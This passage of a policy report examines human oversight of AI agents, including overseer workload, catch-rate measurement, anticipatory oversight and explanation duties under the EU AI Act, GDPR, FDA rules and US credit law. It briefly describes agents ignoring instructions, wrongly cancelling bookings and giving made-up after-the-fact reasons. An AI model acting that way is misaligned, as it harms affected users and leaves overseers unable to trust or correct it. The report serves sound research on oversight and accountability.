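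Workload is one likely reason. Although 83% said agents had reduced their work, 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. More than two-thirds agreed that nobody could review agents' code line by line fast enough to keep up. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. This fits the idea that people check more when they have something specific to check.

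*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Most of the developers rarely watched their agents at work. Many assumed that an agent had followed its plan, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer had to stop an agent and start again because correcting it partway through did not get it back on track. The same developer did not choose the agent's model, because a different team had set the agent up. Agents have improved since then, but the interviews show that even skilled users can lack some of the understanding and control that oversight requires.

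### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator takes the blame for a system that the operator could not really control, which protects the system and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although that part protects the people inside.

Suppose the airline has a supervisor approve 400 cancellations in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. The supervisor sees the booking number and the agent's reason but not the ticket type. After the wrongful cancellation, the airline could truthfully tell the passenger that a member of staff had approved it. The supervisor had formal authority over the cancellation but lacked the information and time to review it properly.

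*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer by separating answerability from blame. Someone who is answerable for harm owes the people affected an account of it, which may be a justification or an excuse. Blame is appropriate only if that account fails. The paper argues that people can be answerable without being at fault, as long as their role required them to guard against this kind of harm and they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

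On this view, the supervisor is a poor choice to answer for the cancellation, because the managers who set the agent's permissions and the supervisor's workload had far more opportunity to prevent it. The developer may be answerable too, since Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding one party responsible reduces another's responsibility.

An employer could still ignore this distinction. If the airline treats anything short of a perfect account from the supervisor as misconduct, "answerable" will mean much the same as "to blame". Baum and colleagues also consider only cases where one person supervises one or more agents. They leave out cases where the overseer is an institution or where several people share the role, as they would at most airlines.

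### Making oversight real

Training is the usual remedy for poor oversight. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models if they are also trained to use AI. But the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect general warnings to help much. Practice on realistic errors seems more promising, especially on cases where the agent's explanation sounds right to an expert but does not match the record.

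Training cannot make up for an impossible workload. Participants in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took about four minutes to check a run with the improved display. At that rate, checking a million conversations would take almost 67,000 hours, or about a year's work for 40 full-time staff. If the staff did no better than those participants, they would still accept nearly half of the wrong results. An airline could limit the number of reviews per shift, but it would then have to choose which actions need a person's approval.

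Supervisors with the authority to refuse an agent's actions need to be able to use it in practice. A supervisor who can reject a cancellation but has to meet a target of 50 approvals an hour has a strong reason to approve it. And if the agent goes ahead by default when nobody responds in time, a busy supervisor will approve actions by doing nothing.

None of these measures shows whether overseers actually catch errors. An organisation can find out by adding known errors to the cases they review:

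catch rate = (wrong actions that the overseer stops) / (wrong actions that the overseer sees)

It should also count how many correct actions the overseer blocks, since an overseer who blocked every action would have a perfect catch rate. Ordinary records are not enough, because an error the overseer misses may never be discovered.

Suppose the airline plants 50 wrongful cancellations in a mock booking system and its supervisors stop 20. The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54%. At that rate, if the agent attempted 2,000 wrongful cancellations a year, about 1,200 would go through. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so the true number going through could be higher. A regulator would still learn more from this imperfect measurement than from a statement that a competent person reviews every cancellation, although the EU's AI Act requires overseers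 of high-risk systems to be competent.

### Judging an agent before it acts

Baum and colleagues argue that overseers of agents have to do much of their work in advance, because there is little point in delegating a task if a person must approve every step, and by the time someone reviews the overall results, the harm may already have happened. In their example, an academic's AI secretary declines meetings for reasons that are individually sensible. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, a pattern the academic could not see from any single refusal.

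They call their alternative anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the overseer writes down its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. For the airline's agent, these might be:

- *Purpose*: move passengers to the flight they want.
- *Limit*: never cancel a ticket that staff can change directly.
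- *Value*: avoid leaving a passenger without a seat, even if this makes the conversation longer.
- *Handover*: ask a supervisor before cancelling any booking for which the passenger does not yet have a confirmed replacement.

After the agent has worked for a while, the overseer reviews what it did, revises the instructions and repeats the process. Overseers therefore do not have to predict every action, which would be impossible for the same reasons that emergent behaviour is hard to foresee, but they must decide which outcomes are unacceptable and when a person must step in. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft instructions in simulations first to find gaps before they affect real passengers.

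Some developers already work partly this way. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions and agreed plans with their agents beforehand. But several felt they had little control over what the agent then did, and one said the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. Written limits therefore need software to enforce them. The airline's agent read the correct fare rule and misapplied it, and it could also misapply a rule against cancelling changeable tickets.

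Baum and colleagues acknowledge that anticipatory oversight can create an illusion of control. A company could produce careful instructions and regular inspection reports without changing how its agent behaves. They also say overseers need protected time and attention, and that a company should postpone using a high-risk agent if it cannot make proper oversight possible. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test whether overseers who work this way catch more errors.

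The handover rule lets an organisation choose where its supervisors spend their time. If it applied to 2% of a million conversations a year, supervisors would review 20,000 cases. At four minutes each, that would take about 1,330 hours, less than one full-time job. The supervisor could then have the ticket data, the fare rule and enough time to compare them before the agent cancelled anything.

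## Duties to explain under European law

An airline might give its supervisors the ticket data, and time to read it, because that is good practice. In the European Union, two laws matter most in deciding whether it must do so and whether it also owes the passenger an explanation. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to pass information down a chain from the developer of a model to the person a decision affects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask how an organisation used their personal data to reach an automated decision about them.

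The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the public, says the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system took a particular action. They may therefore struggle to tell whether a hiring or benefits decision was unfair. But most of the law's explanation duties cover only "high-risk" systems, and as of December 2026 those duties do not yet apply.

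### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or exam marking. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

The first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but a month earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The start date for model providers' duties, given in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, did not change.

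| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Model providers' documentation (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August 2026 (Article 50(2)) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

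Systems that reach the market before the high-risk dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

For agents, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the underlying model would probably count, but rewording the agent's instructions might not, even if it changed the agent's behaviour just as much.

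### From the model's developer to the agent's builder

Most agents run on a model that another company developed. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give builders enough documentation to get a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, the format and maximum length of its inputs, and the kinds of data in its training set.

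None of this explains a particular output. The provider does not have to hand over reasoning traces or activations, help investigate a failed run, or test the model on the builder's task. It can also protect its trade secrets.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this duty underspecified. A provider could report only that its model performs well across many tasks, with a few general caveats, and the builder would have few formal ways to demand more. The builder of the airline's agent might learn how much text the model can read at once, but not that the model applies a rule less reliably when the rule appears among several others.

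The criticism is fair, but fuller disclosure would solve only part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that a model provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once somebody connects its model to particular tools. Builders therefore need longer documents and a way to ask specific questions and run their own tests.

The 2026 amendments provide something like this in one situation. If a company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting an office assistant to screen job applicants, it takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

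An airline that builds its own agent on a rented model is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop a system for their own use. This leaves one fewer company in the chain, but the airline depends just as much on the model's developer.

### From the builder to the organisation that uses the agent

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep that documentation for ten years. The documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that certify systems. Article 11 does not give deployers or affected people a right to see it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the amended text of Articles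 11 to 14.

Article 12 is the closest the Act comes to requiring an execution record. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

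For other systems, the law requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A provider could argue that a log of tool calls is enough, even if it omits the text the model received before each action. That text helps investigators find the faulty step.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a rejected job applicant seeks advice after seven months, the employer might already have lawfully deleted the logs.

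Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that describe its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs.

The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system produces no explanations could leave this part out, unless a regulator decided that deployers could not interpret the output without them. Article 13 also does not require explanations to be faithful. A provider could have the agent write reasons after each decision and describe this as an explanation feature, without testing whether those were the real reasons.

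### From the organisation to a competent overseer

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

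The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk.

The article covers several of the conditions professionals need to act on an explanation, but it does not mention time. An overworked overseer may have the required competence and authority but too little time to use them. "Necessary support" could arguably include a manageable workload, but the article sets no limit. It also does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

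The 2026 amendments softened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers remains.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the demands on deployers too light, because deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and environment and so may have the most control over it. They note that Article 26 describes oversight only in general terms, and that the duty to monitor depends on whatever the provider put in the instructions.

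Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must include the provider's oversight measures, so deployers do not seem free to ignore those measures. A deployer might object that the article also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources, but that freedom concerns how it carries the measures out. In practice, vague instructions weaken the requirement. If a provider writes only that "a trained person should review rejections", an employer could comply by having one recruiter approve hundreds of rejections a day.

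### From the organisation to the affected person

From December 2027, deployers that use Annex III systems to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people so. To learn more, people will have to rely on the European Commission's *Article 86*, which entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

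An employer might answer a rejected applicant like this:

"Our agent ranked 300 applications, and a recruiter read the top 20. Yours came 140th, mainly because the agent found no evidence of the driving licence the job requires."

The applicant could check this against their application and point out that the licence was on page two. Article 86 does not entitle them to the execution record, the agent's instructions or an account of what happened inside the model.

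The right has several limits:

- The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The system must fall under Annex III, and not under its entry for critical infrastructure. A patient harmed by an AI component in a surgical robot would usually have to look elsewhere.
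- The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The Act's preamble adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social ministry, similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

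By that standard, the employer's answer above is useful because it gives a reason the applicant can check. An answer such as "We used AI to support a holistic assessment of your profile" would describe the system's role but give the applicant nothing to dispute.

The postponement did not change the wording of Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026, but it leaves the article without practical effect until December 2027. The rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk do not apply until then, so no system yet legally belongs to the category that triggers the right. The Commission gave this explanation in slides included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The slides concerned an earlier draft with a more flexible timetable, but the reasoning still holds because the final law postpones the same classification rules.

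The exemption for older systems could delay the right further. It covers "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers as well as providers. If courts apply that definition literally, an employer could keep using a recruitment agent released in early 2027 for years without owing rejected applicants an Article 86 explanation, as long as the agent's design did not change significantly.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act does not let individuals sue over a breach, but they can complain to a national authority or bring a claim under another law.

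### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they are informed by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The passenger should therefore have seen a clear notice before typing anything. Other parts of the article cover deepfakes, emotion recognition and the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content.

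The article does not require the airline to say what its agent can do, how often it misapplies fare rules or why it cancelled a booking. A notice at the top of the chat might lead a careful passenger to ask for a human, but it would not help them work out what had gone wrong.

Agents also complicate this duty. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies transparency across chains with several parties as a problem specific to agents. For instance, an agent that emails a hotel on a passenger's behalf may be dealing with an employee who never chose to use it and never saw the notice in the airline's chat.

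### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on contractual necessity or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

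Article 15 gives the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The organisation normally has a month to reply.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result.

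The Court held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

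The agency could not refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that would normally have excluded access in such cases.

The ruling concerned a credit score, but two parts of it bear directly on agents. The Court rejected a description of every step as an explanation, which rules out answering the passenger with the raw execution record. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation, so a fluent reason that the agent made up afterwards should not be enough.

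The suggested counterfactual is less helpful in the airline case. It suits a credit score, which depends on the person's data, but the airline's agent applied the wrong rule. The airline would have to explain what would have happened if the agent had applied the correct rule to the same data.

The main limit of Article 22 of the GDPR is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a recruiter seriously considers an application and then rejects it, Article 22 does not apply, even if the agent's ranking influenced the recruiter. Article 86 of the AI Act will cover that situation. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, Article 22 still applies if a human gives only token approval. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company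 draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore apply to an employer whose recruiters nearly always follow the agent's ranking.

The Commission proposed changes to these GDPR rules in November 2025, in a separate bill. One change would restate Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may use solely automated decisions, and make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Another would let organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. People would still have a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but a company could try to refuse a request from a passenger preparing a compensation claim by arguing that the passenger was only looking for evidence. Regulation 2026/1744 did not amend the GDPR.

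### The airline agent and a recruitment agent

Suppose a large employer uses an agent that reads applications, ranks the candidates, interviews some of them by chat and sends the rejections. The law treats this agent very differently from the airline's.

| Question | Airline agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is it high-risk? | Probably not | Yes |
| Must people learn that it is an AI? | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, if it chats with them; from December 2027, the employer must also tell applicants that it uses the agent to assess them |
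| Does the AI Act require logs? | No | Yes, from December 2027, for at least six months |
| Does the AI Act require a competent overseer? | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Is there a right to an explanation under Article 86? | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Is there a right to an explanation under the GDPR? | Probably | Yes, if no human genuinely makes the decision |

The December 2027 dates assume that the recruitment agent is new or significantly changed by then.

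Customer service isn't an Annex III use. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents mainly under Article 50 and the GDPR, and treat them as high-risk only if they feed into decisions on credit or insurance. Aviation's product-safety rules don't change this, because under the 2026 regulation systems meant only for user assistance or service efficiency have no safety function.

The passenger's best route is therefore the GDPR. The data protection authorities' guidelines give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, and no human took part in this one. The airline could reply that the agent was only carrying out the passenger's own request to fly on Friday, but the passenger never agreed to a cancellation. If the GDPR applies, a sufficient answer might be:

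"Our automated system handled your request without human review. It cancelled your booking because it wrongly applied the rule for basic economy tickets, which cannot be changed, to your standard ticket. Under the correct rule, it could have moved you to the Friday flight."

The passenger can also ask for a copy of their personal data, whether or not the decision was fully automated. The copy should include the chat and the booking details, but it is less certain whether it would include the agent's working note that the ticket could not be changed, which would be the most useful evidence. The AI Act would not have required the airline to keep that note.

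Recruitment is one of the Commission's examples of high risk. The Act exempts Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, so an agent that only scheduled interviews might be exempt. An agent that ranks people would not qualify, because the exemption never covers systems that profile individuals.

Employers who use a general-purpose agent instead of specialised recruitment software may also fall under these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

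Until December 2027, though, a rejected applicant has to rely on much the same law as the airline passenger. The applicant may be worse off, since an employer can more easily show than an airline can that a human made the final decision.

### Agents that change after approval

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if they show untraceable behavioural drift, meaning changes in behaviour during use. For example, a recruitment agent that remembers which candidates its users preferred might gradually mark down people with career breaks.

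The Act allows for systems that adapt, but it distinguishes changes the provider planned for from a "substantial modification". That is a change outside the provider's original assessment that affects whether the system complies with the law, or that alters its intended purpose. A substantial modification generally calls for a new assessment. Article 12 also requires logs that help identify situations which could lead to one. If the provider can't trace how the agent's behaviour has changed, it can't show whether the agent has been substantially modified, and its logs don't serve the purpose Article 12 requires.

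The conclusion follows fairly directly from those provisions, but some high-risk agents could still be lawful. A provider could fix the model version, limit or reset the agent's memory, record every change to its instructions and regularly repeat a standard set of tests. The agent might still behave unpredictably, but the provider could then trace changes in its behaviour. The requirements do not apply to recruitment agents until December 2027, so providers have time to build agents this way.

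Gardhouse and colleagues raise a different problem, which affects even an agent that never changes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform accurately and consistently, and providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. These requirements suit a credit-scoring model, but many of an agent's tasks have no single correct result. Their example is an agent that must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities when allocating scarce housing assistance. A deployer could not learn much about such an agent from an accuracy figure.

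### Official guidance on agents

The Act does not define "agent". According to Nannini and colleagues, as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour after release. In a short answer, the Commission's help desk for the Act treats an agent as an AI system that contains at least one general-purpose model, but it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

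The draft guidelines of May 2026 clarify when a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk. The July amendments name "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that certification bodies use when they apply to assess particular technologies. The code gives employers no information about what an agent has to explain.

Technical standards should eventually fill some of the gaps. They are voluntary, but companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. One draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the European standards bodies were aiming to finish the set by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues expect the standards to partly address agents. They cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

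### Does the Act ask too much?

Many companies complain instead that the Act is too demanding, and EU lawmakers partly agreed. The preamble to the 2026 regulation describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and says the duty to ensure AI literacy was particularly burdensome for smaller companies.

Agents add to the burden because they can fall under several laws at once. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act alongside eight other EU laws that may apply to an agent's provider, including rules on cybersecurity, data sharing and product liability, and propose a 12-step compliance process. A small company building a recruitment agent may reasonably doubt that it can afford to complete this process.

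The preamble is weaker evidence against the explanation duties themselves. It attributes the heavy burden to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and does not single out explanations as too expensive. That supports delaying the duties until companies know how to comply, but not dropping them. Delay also disadvantages people who have no say in the timetable. If an agent helps a recruiter reject a job applicant in 2027, but the recruiter makes the final decision, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under either law.

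The Act may also require too much paperwork and too little explanation. The provider of a recruitment agent will have to write technical documentation, enter the agent in an EU database and keep its files for ten years. But the Act does not clearly require the agent's log to include the text the model processed before ranking an applicant, even though the employer may need that text to explain the ranking accurately to the applicant.

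## Who receives the explanation in medicine, finance and engineering standards

Under the AI Act, information passes along a chain of companies and people. Other rules, some much older than AI agents, usually direct it to one main recipient, who is expected to act on it.

| Arrangement | Main recipient | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | Doctor or other health professional | Reject a recommendation |
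| Learned intermediary doctrine | Prescriber | Choose another drug or warn the patient |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | Reviewing physician | Block early prescriptions and correct later ones |
| US credit notice | Loan applicant | Correct an error or apply elsewhere |
| Model-risk rules for banks | Internal validators and supervisors | Restrict a model or demand changes |
| Embedded evaluators at AI developers | Outside specialists | Report to the company and, within limits, to the public |

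The engineering standard IEEE 7001 and Singapore's framework for agents address several audiences at once.

### Software that a doctor can check

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act takes some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Its makers then avoid the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require a review before sale. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the FDA issued its latest guidance on it in January 2026. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the four conditions that software has to meet:

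- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors and laboratory tests.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not mainly rely on the software.

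The last condition gives companies a commercial reason to explain their software. The FDA recommends that they state who should use the software and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown, with the most important information first, because too much detail would make the review harder.

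Professionals also need time to review an explanation. The FDA considers how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates, because people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when they are in a hurry. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can in practice avoid regulation as a device. The FDA does treat the tool as a device if it predicts that risk over the next 24 hours. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings.

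Software for patients gets no exemption under this section, even if it provides a good explanation. Congress treated a doctor's ability to read an explanation as a substitute for regulation, but not a patient's. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's other digital health policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. Some of those policies are lenient towards low-risk products, so the FDA does not closely regulate every health app.

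The exemption depends on what the software is for, and companies do not have to show that doctors catch its errors. This is a serious weakness because radiologists in an earlier experiment followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning behind them was flawed as when it was sound. The biased pneumonia models that misled hospital clinicians would not have qualified for the exemption, because they analysed X-rays.

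An agent might read a patient's notes, look up the guidelines and recommend an antibiotic. If it missed a note about an allergy, its explanation could still be clear and medically sensible. The doctor could check the recommendation against the facts on the screen, but would have to search the notes to find the allergy. The FDA's advice to show what is unknown helps only if the software detects that something is missing. An agent that also ordered the drug would probably fall outside the exemption, because it would be doing more than giving a recommendation.

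### The learned intermediary

Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, a prescription drug's manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, and does not have to warn each patient directly. A federal appeals court used the phrase "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* in 1966, and most states now follow the doctrine.

Courts have given several reasons for having manufacturers warn the doctor rather than the patient. A doctor can weigh a drug's risks against a particular patient's condition, which the manufacturer has never seen. The patient cannot legally get the drug without a prescription, so the warning reaches someone who can prevent the harm. Courts have also worried that direct warnings could frighten patients away from treatment they need or interfere with their doctor's advice.

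The patient still has a right to information, because the separate law of informed consent requires the doctor to discuss the important risks. The manufacturer is protected from liability only if it adequately warned the doctor.

The exceptions mostly cover situations in which nobody exercises that kind of judgement:

- *Mass vaccination*: in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic gave a baby a polio vaccine without a doctor assessing the child. The court held that the manufacturer had to make sure a warning reached the family.
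- *Contraceptive pills*: the highest court in Massachusetts required direct warnings in 1985, partly because women choose the pill more actively than most drugs and may see their doctor only once a year.
- *Advertising to patients*: New Jersey's Supreme Court recognised this exception in 1999, reasoning that a company which sells directly to patients can also warn them. Few other courts have followed it.

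More generally, under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a manufacturer should warn health professionals who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It should warn the patient if it knows or has reason to know that the professionals will not be in that position.

This test is also useful for agents, although the doctrine was developed for drugs and medical devices and does not automatically apply to an airline. The passenger in the airline example dealt directly with the agent, just as the family in *Reyes* dealt with a clinic where no doctor assessed their child. Warning the airline's supervisors that the agent sometimes misapplies fare rules would have protected the passenger only if a supervisor had reviewed the cancellation with enough time and access to the ticket data.

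### Utah's prescribing pilot

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Utah began a trial in October 2026 in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients. The AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments, and physicians review its work in three stages.

| Stage | What the physician does | What the physician can still change |
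|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription | The treatment, before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | Further treatment, and how the AI handles later patients |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The same, but only for problems that show up in the sample |

This limits how many patients an early fault could affect and gives the company and the state evidence before they relax supervision. But 500 cases are enough to reveal only fairly common errors. If the AI chose wrongly for 1 patient in 100, a physician who recognised every mistake would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one in the first 100 cases. If it chose wrongly for 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 10% in the first 100 cases and about 39% in all 500. Even 500 reviews without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6%.

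The weekly sample can show whether the AI is getting worse overall, but it offers little protection to any one patient. A physician who checked 50 of 1,000 prescriptions a week would have a 5% chance of reviewing any particular mistake. Weekly sampling may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild and end when treatment stops, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that prescribes blood thinners.

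An earlier pilot in Utah covers more drugs and started with more reviews. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an AI agent from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians check its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. These patients already have a prescription, so a human prescriber has judged at least once that the drug suits them, whereas Nolla's AI makes that first judgement itself.

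Nolla's pilot combines explanations to physicians with contractual limits on the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. The company must show the state its user terms before launch and needs written agreement from every signatory to change the approved safety protocol. Its advertising may not suggest that Utah endorses the product.

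After the 100th patient, it is less clear who acts as the learned intermediary for the drugs themselves. The manufacturer's warnings still reach physicians, but no physician decides beforehand whether a particular patient should use the cream. A court that followed the restatement might conclude that the manufacturer has to warn patients directly, at least if it knows how Nolla prescribes its product. Until a court decides, the ban on disclaimers gives an injured patient someone to sue.

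### One refused loan, two explanations

Financial rules require two accounts of the same automated decision, one for the person it affects and one for specialists.

A US lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, which is a basic requirement of faithfulness. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

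The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An American-style notice to the applicant who earned €30,000 and had missed two payments could list only "income" and "missed payments", without mentioning that another €10,000 of income would have been enough.

The commentary also lets lenders pick the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with everyone who applied or with people who only just passed. Suppose that, on average, those who only just passed earn €32,000 and have missed 0.4 payments, which gives them a score of 50.

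| Comparison group | Points lost on income | Points lost on missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 | 5 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | 2 | 8 | Missed payments |

With only two factors, the lender would probably list both. A real model may have dozens, so the choice of group could determine which four the applicant sees. Bordt and colleagues warned about this freedom to choose, and the official commentary expressly permits it.

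Even a short notice can be useful, because the applicant knows things that the lender does not. If the notice cites missed payments, someone who has never missed one can tell that the records are wrong. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

The notice works less well when an agent prepares the application. Suppose an agent reads the applicant's payslip and enters the monthly salary as the annual one. The scoring model then refuses the loan. "Income" is a faithful reason for the refusal, but the error occurred when the agent filled in the application. The applicant could easily spot it if the notice gave the income figure the lender used, but the rules do not require that. The rules also do not cover the cancelled flight, because an airline ticket is not credit.

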